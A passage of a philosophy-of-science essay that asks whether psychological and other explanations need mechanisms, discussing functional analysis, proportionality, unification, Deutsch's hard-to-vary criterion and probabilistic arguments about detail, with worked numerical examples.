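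His more surprising example is a set of connections in JIM called fast enabling links. The model keeps track of which features belong to the same geon by making the cells that represent them fire together. The links make this possible by carrying signals at effectively infinite speed, an assumption Hummel and Biederman themselves called "clearly incorrect". Weiskopf considers the links a useful fiction. Distant regions of the brain do seem to synchronise their activity, but no special high-speed fibres connect them for that purpose.

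The layers support Weiskopf's view better than the links do. A model could be right about the stages of recognition even if the same brain networks took part in several of them. But the links matter only because they make cells fire together, and that is already a claim about parts and their activities. If brain recordings showed that the relevant cells never fired together, this piece of the model would be wrong. The links look like the placeholders in a mechanism sketch. Weiskopf resists this comparison because Hummel and Biederman didn't plan to replace the links with something better, but their plans don't change what the links contribute to the explanation.

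A mechanist can also reply that a part may be spread across the brain, as Piccinini and Craver allow, so JIM's layers could be parts of a mechanism. Weiskopf objects that if a part can be a scattered process, it becomes hard to say where a mechanism begins and ends, or what would not count as a mechanism. Povich answers that a system still doesn't count if its organisation makes no difference. The concentration of a fluid, for example, stays the same however its particles are arranged.

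Some of this disagreement is about words. Povich distinguishes the view that a mechanistic explanation only has to provide information about a mechanism from the view that it must also depict one, with neatly located parts like those of a machine. On the more permissive view, an accurate version of JIM would be a mechanistic explanation, and Weiskopf could accept its whole account of recognition while refusing to call it mechanistic. A critic who holds the permissive view can't dismiss a theory just because it leaves out the brain. She has to show that the theory gives no information about how the capacity works, or that the information is wrong.

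### What autonomy would mean

In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf distinguishes two claims about the "autonomy" of psychology. The first is that psychologists may classify things in their own way, so a single component in a psychological model needn't appear as a single thing in a model of the brain. The second is that psychological models can explain psychological phenomena by themselves. In *Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology*, Feest (2003) also distinguishes autonomy of explanation from autonomy of discovery. A psychologist may use facts about the brain to identify the components of the mind, and then give an explanation that doesn't mention the brain.

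The claim about explanation matters most here, because a critic who demands a mechanism denies it. Weiskopf defends it by distinguishing two ways to improve a functional model. If a box in the model is vague, a psychologist can describe its operations more precisely in psychological terms, or a neuroscientist can explain how the brain carries them out. Weiskopf thinks a model can be complete without the neuroscientist's addition, because requiring it would start the same downward regress that worries Rosenberg.

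Povich replies that naming the structure that plays a role does not take the explanation down a level. For example, someone can say that a bimetal strip registers the room's temperature without explaining why metals expand. This is a good answer to the regress, but it shows only that an explanation can name the structure without going further down, not that every explanation must name it. Povich separately argues, much as Craver does, that naming the structure lets people answer more questions and control the system in more ways. That makes the fuller explanation deeper, but it does not make the answer to the original question incomplete.

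In his later work, Piccinini also accepts that a sketch can be somewhat explanatory, and that identifying the components would give the explanation more depth. A review of his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* asks why, if he grants this, he wants to dissuade scientists from purely psychological theorising. The question is fair, because if more detail would improve an explanation, that is a reason to work on it rather than reject it.

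### What functional analyses are and what they should be

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects to the 2011 argument on different grounds. Its author is sympathetic to the sketch thesis but says that Piccinini and Craver argue for the wrong claim. The thesis that functional analyses are mechanism sketches is about what psychologists actually do. Piccinini and Craver defend it by saying that a functional analysis without evidence about the brain wouldn't explain anything. At best, that is a reason why psychologists ought to offer mechanism sketches, and people don't always do what they ought to.

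On this reading, a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch only if the psychologist means her terms to refer to structures in the brain. The author suggests checking whether psychologists replace functional terms with neural ones over time. Catherine Stinson had already described cases in research on memory and attention where they did not. The author doesn't think these cases refute the sketch thesis, since a psychologist may mean to refer to a structure without ever naming it.

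The paper also limits what the thesis could cover. Task analyses, such as explaining the ability to follow a recipe by the abilities to read and to recognise ingredients, assign capacities to a whole person. The author says that these plainly differ in kind from mechanistic explanations, and Cummins's afterimage example appears to be a task analysis. The thesis is more likely to hold for diagrams that divide the mind into components, such as a store of remembered faces.

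Piccinini and Craver could reply that they had always meant that psychologists should offer mechanism sketches, whether or not they intend to. But then Piccinini and Craver need a further argument for treating the missing parts as gaps. A box labelled "controller" in an engineer's drawing is a gap if she meant to describe the device's parts. If she only meant to describe what the device does, a critic has to explain why she should have described the parts too.

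Rumana tries to find the version of the sketch argument that works. She starts from the idea that two explanations belong to the same kind if they represent the same kind of dependence. Behaviour depends on events inside an organism, and every such event involves some object, so an explanation that mentions the events but not the objects leaves out something of the kind it describes. She then concedes that the argument fails for general explanations of a type of behaviour, because the objects may differ between organisms. It also fails when the question is why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why Sternberg's participants took as long to answer when there was a match as when there wasn't, "they checked the whole list" would be a sufficient answer, if true.

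On her account, the argument works only for an explanation of everything that made a difference to one person's behaviour on one occasion. Psychologists seldom want such an explanation, so her concessions mean that the argument does not apply to most of their work.

Even in the remaining case, Rumana thinks there may be a way to keep the two kinds of explanation apart. Whether a participant pulled the correct lever depends on the numbers on the list and on Sternberg's instructions, both of which are outside the participant. An account of the mechanism alone therefore shows only why her arm moved. Explaining how she manages to answer correctly requires showing how the steps inside her fit the task. Rumana offers this argument conditionally, and philosophers who think that a task is just whatever a mechanism does, or evolved to do, will not accept it. If Rumana is right, functional explanations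 are distinct but hardly autonomous, since they have to describe how the task and the mechanism fit together.

### Evidence about parts

Defenders of functional explanation have to grant that facts about a system's parts can refute such an explanation. Cummins granted this for grammar. A set of rules may correctly predict which sentences people accept, but the rules don't explain people's ability unless people actually use them. Similarly, if anatomists showed that no information about distance could reach the parts of the brain that affect apparent size, Cummins's explanation of the afterimage would be false, however well it predicted the shrinking. Weiskopf accepts that physical structure and psychological models constrain each other. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014), which defends the same functionalist view, leaves open how far the two can differ and how to reconcile them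 when they conflict.

Mechanists have to grant that people can know a functional explanation is right before anyone finds the parts. In the nineteenth century, experimenters found that people could match almost any colour by mixing three suitable lights. This was strong evidence that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths, though nobody knew what the receptors were made of. In 1964 researchers measured the pigments in single human cones, the cells responsible for colour vision, and found three kinds. Finding only two would have been strong evidence against the explanation. But people had already had good evidence for it for decades, and they would have been wrong to reject it just because nobody had found the pigments.

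## How much detail an explanation needs

When researchers identified the pigments in the eye's cones, they added depth to an explanation of colour matching that people already had good reason to accept. But more detail may not always improve an explanation, so a theory may be no worse for lacking a mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that philosophers criticise some explanations for including "gory details" and others for hiding the mechanism in a black box. They don't agree on which level of detail is right, or on what would make it right.

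### The pigeon and the red chips

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at red things. Suppose it pecks at a scarlet chip. "Because the chip was scarlet" is a more detailed explanation than "because the chip was red", but most people prefer the second, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

Some arithmetic shows what the extra detail adds. Suppose a bag holds two scarlet chips, two maroon, two yellow and two blue. The pigeon always pecks at the four red ones and never at the others. Before the trainer draws a chip, a peck is as likely as not, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. In general, if the probability of a peck is p, the uncertainty in bits is

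−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is ½, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Learning whether the chip is red removes the whole bit. Learning after that whether it is scarlet or maroon removes 0 bits, because no uncertainty about the pecking is left.

| What someone learns about the chip | Average uncertainty about pecking removed |
|---|---|
| Whether it is scarlet | 0.31 bits |
| Whether it is red | 1 bit |
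| Whether it is red or yellow | 0.31 bits |
| Exactly which of the four colours it is | 1 bit |

In the first row, the chip is scarlet a quarter of the time, and then a peck is certain. Otherwise it is one of six chips, two of which the pigeon pecks at, and the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.69 bits, down from 1. "Scarlet" is too narrow because it leaves out the maroon chips, and "red or yellow" is too broad. Yablo calls a cause "proportional" when its description is specific enough to account for the effect and no more specific than that. The exact colour also removes the full bit, but the difference between scarlet and maroon contributes nothing.

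These figures measure how well someone can predict the pecking, but predicting it isn't enough to explain it. If a lamp behind the pigeon came on exactly when the chip was red, knowing whether the lamp was on would also remove 1 bit of uncertainty about the pecking. But swapping the red chip for a blue one would stop the pigeon and switching off the lamp would not, so only the chip's redness is a difference-maker. Proportionality is a guide to how finely to describe a cause once it is known.

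The right level of detail also depends on what is being explained. If the pigeon pecks at scarlet chips immediately but hesitates over maroon ones, the shade helps explain why it pecked so quickly.

### Explaining by arrangement

Mechanists agree that the organisation of the parts matters, but Levy and Bechtel (2013) observed in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* that mechanists had tended to emphasise the specifics of the parts and what they do. Levy and Bechtel argued that leaving those specifics out can be better for understanding patterns of causal connection. Researchers can then use graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them, to work out how any mechanism with a given pattern will behave. Their example was research on network motifs, which are small patterns that recur in networks, such as networks of genes that switch one another on and off.

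One well-known motif is the feed-forward loop. In one version, a protein X switches on gene Y, and gene Z comes on only when both X and Y's protein are present. When X becomes active, Z stays off until enough of Y's protein has built up. When X becomes inactive, Z switches off at once. So a brief burst of X doesn't switch on Z. This follows from the arrangement and the delay, whatever the molecules are, but working out how long a burst must last requires the rates for the actual molecules.

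The feed-forward loop explanation gives little detail about parts but still describes a mechanism. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, make a similar claim about explanations that cite the shape of a whole network. They discuss Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's work on epidemics. Suppose a thousand people form a ring and each meets only the five nearest people on either side. An infection needs a hundred steps to reach the far side. If the first person infected also has a friend directly opposite, it can reach everyone in about fifty. Watts and Strogatz found that a few such long-range connections can let a disease of low infectiousness cause a massive epidemic. Describing coughs and droplets would do little to explain why those connections matter.

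Krickel and colleagues therefore don't think such explanations need to be completed by replacing the network terms with parts, as mechanism sketches do. Their main example is Alzheimer's disease. The misfolded proteins in patients' brains don't explain why some patients have lost cognitive abilities at a given point in the disease and others have not. In a 2017 study, Yu and colleagues modelled each person's brain as a network of 90 regions, connected by synchronised activity in five frequency bands. In patients, the regions that are normally best connected were the most disrupted, and patients in whom these regions were less well connected had poorer cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that these results are so far only correlations. This is a better objection to the explanation than its lack of molecular detail, because a correlation doesn't show whether the disruption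 causes the decline.

### Showing that details don't matter

Batterman and Rice (2014) go further in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that some very simple models are explanatory because of an account of why many different systems behave alike on a large scale, not because of features the models share with real systems. This account shows that the details distinguishing the systems are irrelevant to their large-scale behavior.

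Magnets illustrate their claim. Iron stops being a permanent magnet when it gets hot enough. The Bactra Review's *A New Kind of Science* describes two ways to study this change. Physicists could try to model all the interactions in iron, which would be extremely difficult, or they could build a toy model with the same symmetries. If they do this properly, the toy model and the iron belong to the same universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences. The toy model then accurately predicts the change in iron and the corresponding change in every other material in the class.

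Batterman and Rice seem to overstate their case when they deny that a model explains through the features it shares with the real system, since physicists choose the toy model because it shares iron's symmetries. But they are right that showing a detail to be irrelevant is different from leaving it out. A physicist who is asked how iron's atoms produce the pattern can answer without describing the atoms, by showing why any atoms with those symmetries would produce it.

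"The details don't matter" can become an excuse if nobody has shown that they don't. *Universality* (2021), a blog post, makes this complaint about self-organised criticality, the theory that many large systems drift by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off a change of any size. The post quotes a claim that this was the only known mechanism that could lead from elementary particles to "life, history, economics, and literature". According to the post, the theory's supporters used the slogan to justify very simple models, and then used it again when a model's output didn't fit reality. But if a model gives the wrong output because it lacks some detail, that detail matters.

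### Only the relevant details

Batterman and Rice also accused mechanists of implying that more accurate detail about a mechanism is always better. Craver denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his reply that he had already said an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that people have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out. This is a weak defence because it still treats the complete description as the ideal and each omission as a concession to human limits.

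Craver and David Kaplan gave a stronger one in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They held that an explanation accounts for one thing rather than another, P rather than P′, and that this contrast determines which details count. Kohar (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their definition of the Salmon-complete mechanism for P rather than P′ as "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to that contrast. Constitutively relevant factors are features of the mechanism that would turn P into P′ if changed in the right way. Craver and Kaplan added that, other things equal, a model with more of the relevant details has more explanatory force than one with fewer.

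Suppose someone asks why a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C rather than 18 °C. The distance between the bimetal strip and the contact is relevant, because a different distance would give a different temperature. The colour of the wires is irrelevant, so including it would not make the explanation more complete. On this definition, an explanation with no wiring diagram can be complete for one contrast and have serious gaps for another.

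Kohar objects to the use of contrasts. When a car is travelling at 90 km/h, one can ask why it isn't travelling at 88, or at 80, or standing still, and so on without end. If every contrast has its own mechanism, the car has an unlimited number of mechanisms, many made of exactly the same parts. This is awkward for Craver, who thinks mechanisms exist whether or not anyone asks about them. It also doesn't fit scientific practice, in which researchers use one model to answer questions about many contrasts.

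Kohar's remedy is to keep one mechanism for each phenomenon and put the contrasts into the answers people give. An answer names some components of the mechanism and the changes to them that would have produced the other outcome. An incomplete description of the mechanism is often enough for this. Someone who knows that pressing the accelerator less would have slowed the car to 80 km/h can explain why it went faster than that without knowing how fuel burns. This seems a clear improvement, and it keeps the most useful part of Craver and Kaplan's proposal, which is that a critic who thinks a theory lacks detail has to say which contrast it fails to explain.

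Neither version settles how fine-grained an explanation should be, which was Franklin-Hall's complaint about mechanists. The atoms in the bimetal strip appear to be relevant, because the heating could also have stayed off if they had moved differently. Proportionality helps because once someone knows that the strip is touching the contact, learning where each atom is removes no further uncertainty about whether the heating is on, just as learning the shade removed none about whether the pigeon would peck.

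### The case for including everything

Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, thinks most philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from cases like the pigeon. He argues that more information always improves an explanation, and that omitting a detail helps only when doing so makes the explanation more informative. He resolves the apparent paradox by dividing an explanation into a base, which describes the circumstances, and a link, an "if … then" statement that connects them to the result.

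In one of his examples, Bob coughs during a concert and the conductor is annoyed. Anyone's cough would have annoyed him. Bradley's preferred explanation is:

- Base: Bob coughed.
- Link: If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed.

The condition "if someone coughs" makes a link more informative than "if Bob coughs" does, because it also covers Alice. But as a statement of fact, "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". So details should go into the base and stay out of the link's condition. In the pigeon example, the base is that the chip is scarlet, and the link is that the pigeon pecks if the chip is red. The explanation also needs the principle that scarlet is a kind of red.

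Bradley accepts that the base should then go down to fundamental physics. He imagines an unusually curious ancient Greek who asks why Socrates died. She learns that he drank poison, then that the poison was hemlock, then that hemlock contains coniine, which paralyses muscles by blocking certain receptors, and then how coniine and the receptors interact physically. Bradley thinks the explanation improves at every step. He attributes most people's wish to stop sooner to their limited time and interest, which affect how useful an explanation is to them but not how good it is.

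One objection to the view that more detail always improves an explanation is that adding that Socrates held the cup in his left hand does not better explain his death by hemlock. Bradley replies with a story about Dexter, a god who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. Someone who knows about Dexter, and knows that Socrates is right-handed, will be puzzled by his death until she learns which hand he used. Bradley concludes that any information can explain any phenomenon, given suitable background knowledge, so more information is always better. But the choice of hand affects whether Socrates dies only if Dexter exists, so the story gives no reason to include that detail in a world without him.

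Bradley also replies to the argument from contrasts by pointing out that a detailed explanation can work if it comes with the right contrast. "Scarlet rather than maroon" doesn't explain why the pigeon pecked, but "scarlet rather than turquoise" does. However, "red rather than turquoise" works equally well. Saying "scarlet" instead of "red" adds information about the chip but not about the pecking. Bradley thinks this information improves the explanation, while his opponents think it is only a further fact.

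Bradley's view is more damaging to functional explanations, because he thinks functional links in general are true by definition and so contain no information about the world. This is a fair criticism of "Substances with a dormitive power cause sleep", the link that Molière's doctors rely on, but it is less convincing against explanations that break a capacity into simpler ones. "The thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than 20 °C" could be false of a particular device, and so could the claim that people search a whole list of numbers before they answer.

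Even if Bradley is right, his view doesn't justify rejecting a theory because it lacks a mechanism. He would agree that such a theory could be better, but he would say the same about every explanation, including mechanistic ones, and a fault that all explanations share can't be a reason to reject one of them.

### What the detail is worth

Another proposal is that the right amount of detail depends on who is asking. In a summary of his work for the London School of Economics, the philosopher David Kinney considers Jones, a smoker who develops lung cancer. Doctors could say he got it because he smoked, or because he smoked a certain number of cigarettes, but nobody would want a list with the date and time of each one. For Kinney, an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person when it contains all the information she would pay for and none that is worthless to her.

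He tests this on Smith, a life-insurance agent deciding whether to sell a policy to someone like Jones. If she never insures smokers, knowing how many cigarettes Jones smokes is worth nothing to her, because it can't change her decision. But suppose half of all smokers are light smokers and half are heavy smokers, and she would expect to make £200 on each light smoker and lose £600 on each heavy one. If she can't tell them apart, she expects to lose an average of £200 per smoker, so she turns them all away. If she could learn how many cigarettes each one smokes, she would insure only the light smokers and gain an average of £100 per smoker who applies. So she should be willing to pay up to £100 for that detail, and an explanation of Jones's cancer that includes it is better for her.

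Kinney's account works well for the complaint that a theory isn't good enough to act on. A critic can show that she would act differently if she knew the mechanism, and how bad a mistake would be for her. The account works less well for the complaint that a theory doesn't explain. Two people may value different details without disagreeing about why Jones became ill, and the doctors' explanation doesn't get worse if Smith retires. Scientists also often can't tell in advance which details will be valuable. When a reader pressed him on research done for its own sake, Kinney said that such research was extremely worthwhile and that he was only trying to explain why people sometimes prefer less detail.

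Some philosophers want a standard for how much detail an explanation needs that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Franklin-Hall has called such a standard a "holy grail", and Kinney doubts that it is worth looking for. Proportionality comes fairly close, but even it applies only after someone has chosen what to explain.

### The feeling that something is missing

Critics of a theory often begin with a sense that it leaves something out, and psychologists have studied when people have this sense. Korman and Khemlani's *How people detect incomplete explanations* reports that Miyake found that people explaining how a sewing machine works alternate between feeling that they understand it and feeling that they need to know more.

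In Korman and Khemlani's first experiment, 51 people recruited online imagined they were teachers marking students' explanations of an unfamiliar event. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). All were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo. Some were chains with an intermediate step: releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, and engaging the pump causes it to narrow an aperture. Others gave two separate causes of one effect, or two separate effects of one cause. The rest gave a single cause and its effect, with no intermediate step.

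| Form of explanation | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with an intermediate step | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Two causes of one effect | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Two effects of one cause | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| One cause, no intermediate step | 2.71 | not included |

Korman and Khemlani had predicted that people would find an explanation complete if they could picture it as a single possibility. The longer chains fit that prediction, but people rated the single-step explanations 0.85 points lower, although those are even easier to picture. This unexpected result is the most interesting one for understanding the demand for mechanism. People found an explanation more complete when it put something between the cause and the effect, even though they had no way of knowing whether the pump mattered or whether the story was true.

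Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with a good or a bad explanation, and added irrelevant information about the brain to half of the explanations. Lay people and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the added information, especially when the explanations were bad, but neuroscience experts did not. Other researchers later replicated the effect. In 2016 Emily Hopkins and colleagues found that people preferred explanations in several sciences when they mentioned smaller components or more fundamental processes, even if these added nothing to the logic.

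So a critic's sense that something is missing is weak evidence of a real gap, since adding irrelevant detail can remove that sense. It is still some evidence, because all of Weisberg's groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Korman and Khemlani also cite a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people judged explanations to be worse the more incomplete they seemed (a correlation of −0.65). They warn, though, that completeness and quality don't always go together. For example, some astronomers explain irregularities in the solar system by an unseen ninth planet. This explanation accounts for many observations, although nobody can say what the planet is made of.

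These ratings cannot settle the dispute between Bradley and his opponents, because Weisberg and colleagues had to decide which explanations were good and which information was irrelevant before they could show that people were mistaken. If the added facts about the brain were true, Bradley could say that the people who welcomed them were right.

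## Explanatory reach and what missing detail shows about truth

A theory may make up for a missing mechanism with explanatory reach, as the tenant's account of the thermostat does. Some philosophers think that explaining means covering many facts with few assumptions. If they are right, a critic who asks for a broad theory's mechanism may be asking for the wrong thing.

### Fewer facts to take for granted

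Friedman (1974) gives the best-known early argument for this view in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can derive the gas law from this theory. Friedman says that if the theory did nothing else, it would add nothing to our understanding, because we would have replaced one brute fact with another. But physicists can also use the laws of mechanics to derive how fast gases diffuse (Graham's law) and how much heat it takes to warm a gas. They can even derive Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. So instead of accepting all these facts separately, we now need to accept only the laws of mechanics.

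A mechanist would say that the kinetic theory explains because it describes the molecules. Friedman thinks it explains because so much else follows from the same laws, and that a mechanism that accounted for only one fact would not help. This seems too strong, since someone who finds the bimetal strip in her thermostat has surely learned why the thermostat clicks, even if no other device works that way. Friedman could answer that the strip helps because all metals expand when heated, so the clicking follows from something she already accepts. That is a good answer, and it suggests that finding a mechanism is often a way of unifying facts.

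Friedman's view is also a reply to the critic who responds to every answer by asking how that works. An explanation can rest on facts as strange and unexplained as those of quantum mechanics, as long as it leaves us with fewer unexplained facts than before.

To make this precise, Friedman needed a way to count facts. Otherwise someone could join the gas law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and claim to have reduced four laws to one. He proposed that two statements count separately if people can have sufficient grounds for accepting one that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. The joined statement still counts as at least four, because each part has its own evidence. Newton's laws reduce the count because a few of them can replace a long list of such statements. But Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what makes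 grounds independent, though his method of counting depends on it.

### Real and spurious unification

Philip Kitcher, who found technical faults in Friedman's definition, proposed counting patterns of argument instead of facts. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, gives one of Kitcher's examples, called common descent:

1. Two groups of organisms descend from a common ancestor.
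2. The ancestor had a certain trait.
3. The trait is heritable.
4. Nothing happened along either line of descent to change it.
5. So both groups have the trait.

A biologist can use this pattern to explain why bats and whales both feed their young on milk, and to explain thousands of other traits. For Kitcher, a set of patterns unifies more when it contains fewer patterns and yields more conclusions. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that it is hard to find arguments that fit them. Without this condition, the best pattern would be "it is so because it is so", since it yields every accepted fact.

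Stringency doesn't exclude every empty pattern, though. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, imagines a scientific pattern whose conclusions all have the form "X is bigger than the moon". Someone could replace it with the pattern "X is bigger than the moon, so X is bigger than the moon", and allow only the values of X for which the original pattern worked. The replacement yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, but it explains nothing. Kitcher had tried to exclude such cases by rejecting any pattern that would yield every sentence if its restrictions were lifted. The replacement passes this test because, even without restrictions, it yields only sentences of the form "X is bigger than the moon".

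Gijsbers thinks that Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by counting the facts that remain underived, because deriving a fact from itself doesn't reduce that number. On their account, adding a hypothesis also reduces unification more than explaining one observation increases it, so a mechanism invented to account for a single fact makes knowledge less unified.

Roland has a different objection to Kitcher. We could put "God willed that" in front of each premise of every pattern in science, and add the premise "Whatever God wills obtains". The new patterns would yield the same conclusions, there would be just as many of them, and they would be just as stringent. They would arguably unify more, because they all share a form. The natural reply is that God contributes nothing to these explanations, but Roland points out that Kitcher judges what contributes to an explanation by looking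 at the patterns science has accepted, and here the dispute is over which patterns to accept.

### Hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch distinguishes real reach from spurious reach differently. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defines reach as the ability of some explanations to solve problems beyond the ones they were created to solve. He thinks explanations have reach when they are hard to vary, which means that changing their details would spoil them.

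He contrasts two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, Persephone has married Hades, the god of the underworld, and a magic seed compels her to visit him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter is sad and makes the world cold. This story is detailed and even has something like a mechanism, but almost any of the details could be different. Another kind of magic could replace the seed. Persephone might have escaped, and might now cool the underworld each spring in revenge, driving its hot air up to us and causing summer.

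The true explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. The details matter to this explanation, and people can check them separately, such as the fact that a surface facing a source of heat gets warmer than one slanting away from it. Astronomers first proposed the tilt to explain why the sun's height in the sky changes during the year. With a little knowledge of heat, the tilt also explained the seasons, including why the southern hemisphere has them in reverse and why the tropics have none. If the seasons had turned out to be the same everywhere, defenders of the theory could not have adjusted it to fit. The Greeks, by contrast, could easily have adapted their myth to the reversed seasons by saying that Demeter drives the warmth south.

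Deutsch argues that nobody can limit the reach of a good explanation at will. An ancient astronomer who disliked what the tilt of the Earth's axis implied about distant countries could have claimed that the tilt theory predicts the seasons correctly in the known world, but that everywhere else they come at the same times as at home. This claim would have fitted all his evidence. But he would then have had to deny that the tilt causes the seasons even at home, which would have left him with a rule of thumb instead of an explanation.

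This also answers Roland's puzzle, since one could replace God with Demeter throughout and keep every conclusion. And it lets critics ask "What could you change in this theory and still explain the same facts?", which is a better question than "What is the mechanism?" Continental drift and intelligent design both lacked a mechanism, but the answer to that question would be very different for each. However, Deutsch defines an explanation as a statement of what is there, what it does, and how and why, so a formula with wide reach but no account of how things work wouldn't satisfy him.

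It is harder to measure how hard to vary a theory is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a score for an explanation E:

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the explanation's accuracy and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, where small changes don't improve the score. If the logarithm is to base 2, for instance, an assumption that adds three units of complexity has to make the explanation more than eight times as accurate to improve the score. Replacing Demeter with another god leaves the score about the same, so the myth is on a plateau rather than a peak. But the score depends on how one measures complexity, and even if no nearby variant is better than an explanation, a very different theory might be.

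### The cost of reach

Theories with wide reach often have less detail, and this may be hard to avoid. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) argued that population modelers must give up some generality, realism or precision to get more of the others. A model of the cod in one bay may be realistic and precise but useless anywhere else. The classic equations for predators and prey give exact numbers for many species, but they assume that predators never get full. A diagram that shows only that more predators mean fewer prey may be general and realistic but gives no numbers.

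Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that these properties sometimes can't vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off. Suppose an ecologist adds a term for disease to an equation for population growth. Setting the term to zero gives back the old equation, so the new one covers more populations and is more realistic, with no obvious loss of precision.

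Levins replied that he had been describing trade-offs in building models, and that his critics had turned this into a classification of the models themselves. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends him, and attributes the trade-off to the complexity of biological systems and the severe limits of the people who study them. On this reading, Levins is probably right. An ecologist can always add another term to a model, but she then has to measure it in every population she wants the model to cover. So it is often unreasonable to expect a new theory to be both broad and detailed, though less so once researchers have better instruments.

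In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis (2013) uses the trade-off to argue against Piccinini and Craver's claim that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. He asks whether generality is one of the aims of mechanistic explanation. If it is, a psychologist who gives up detail to gain generality is pursuing a legitimate aim, and her analysis can still be satisfactory. If it isn't, functional analyses have different aims from mechanistic explanations and so are not a kind of mechanistic explanation. The mechanist's best option is probably to accept generality as an aim and say that functional analyses achieve it by compromising on other aims. But then a critic can't call an analysis defective just because it is a sketch.

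### Why detail lowers probability

None of this shows that theories with wide reach are true. Gijsbers thinks that unifying power matters to explanation only to the extent that it gives us a reason to believe something. Whether unifying power gives us such a reason, and whether missing detail is a reason to disbelieve a theory, are questions about probability.

Suppose a visitor to the tenant's flat notices that the room stays warm. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a thermostat is responsible (T). If one is, she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it works by a bimetal strip (M). The probability of the more detailed theory is then

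P(T and M) = P(T) × P(M given T) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

Adding the strip makes the theory a quarter as likely, because there are now more ways for it to be false. By leaving the strip out, the visitor isn't claiming that the thermostat has no mechanism. Her 0.4 already covers strips, chips and any other mechanism. So adding a guess about the mechanism can never make a theory more probable. The longer chains that Korman and Khemlani's participants found more complete also made more claims, so they had more ways to be wrong. The same reasoning counts against Roland's theological science, since its premises imply the ordinary ones and add to them.

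Discovering a mechanism, unlike guessing one, can strongly support a theory. If the visitor opens the case and watches a strip switch the heating on and off, she can be almost certain of T. If she learns that no such strip controls the heating, the detailed theory is false, but the probability of T falls only from 0.4 to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Refuting one proposed mechanism therefore weakens the broad theory much less than it may appear to.

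Karl Popper thought that scientists should look for theories with a lot of content, which rule out many possible observations and so give people many chances to refute them. He didn't think scientists should look for probable theories, because the safest theory is one that says almost nothing. "A thermostat with a bimetal strip" has more content than "a thermostat", because finding a chip instead of a strip would refute only the first description.

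This is a good reason to propose mechanisms and test them. But a theory becomes more likely to be true by passing tests it could have failed, not merely by being easier to refute. Reach also adds content, because a theory about the seasons on every tilted planet rules out more than a theory about the Earth's seasons alone. Popper's argument therefore supports broad theories as well as detailed ones. Deutsch points out that being testable is not enough. The Persephone myth was testable, since the Greeks could have refuted it by learning that Australia has its warm season during their winter.

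### A detailed theory against a broad one

How much the evidence favours a detailed theory or a broad one depends on what each predicted. Suppose there are twenty possible outcomes. The detailed theory describes a mechanism that bears on five of them, and gives each of those a probability of 0.9. It gives each of the other fifteen 0.5, because it has no bearing on them. The broad theory gives each of the twenty 0.7. If the outcomes are independent, one can compare the theories by multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened.

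| What happened | Detailed theory | Broad theory | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 outcomes near the mechanism occurred | 0.59 | 0.17 | detailed, 3.5 to 1 |
| 10 of the other 15 occurred | 0.000031 | 0.000069 | broad, 2.2 to 1 |
| 12 of the other 15 occurred | 0.000031 | 0.00037 | broad, 12 to 1 |

If all five occur along with ten of the others, the evidence as a whole favours the detailed theory by about 1.6 to 1. If twelve of the others occur, it favours the broad theory by about 3.5 to 1, so two outcomes out of twenty are enough to reverse the result. The detailed theory gains a lot from its five confident predictions, but the broad theory can make up for this if enough of its many modest predictions come true.

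These ratios show only which theory the evidence favours. Which theory is more probable also depends on how probable each was beforehand. If the detailed theory began at a quarter of the broad theory's probability, evidence that favoured it by 1.6 to 1 would still leave the broad theory ahead by about 2.6 to 1.

### When a search finds nothing

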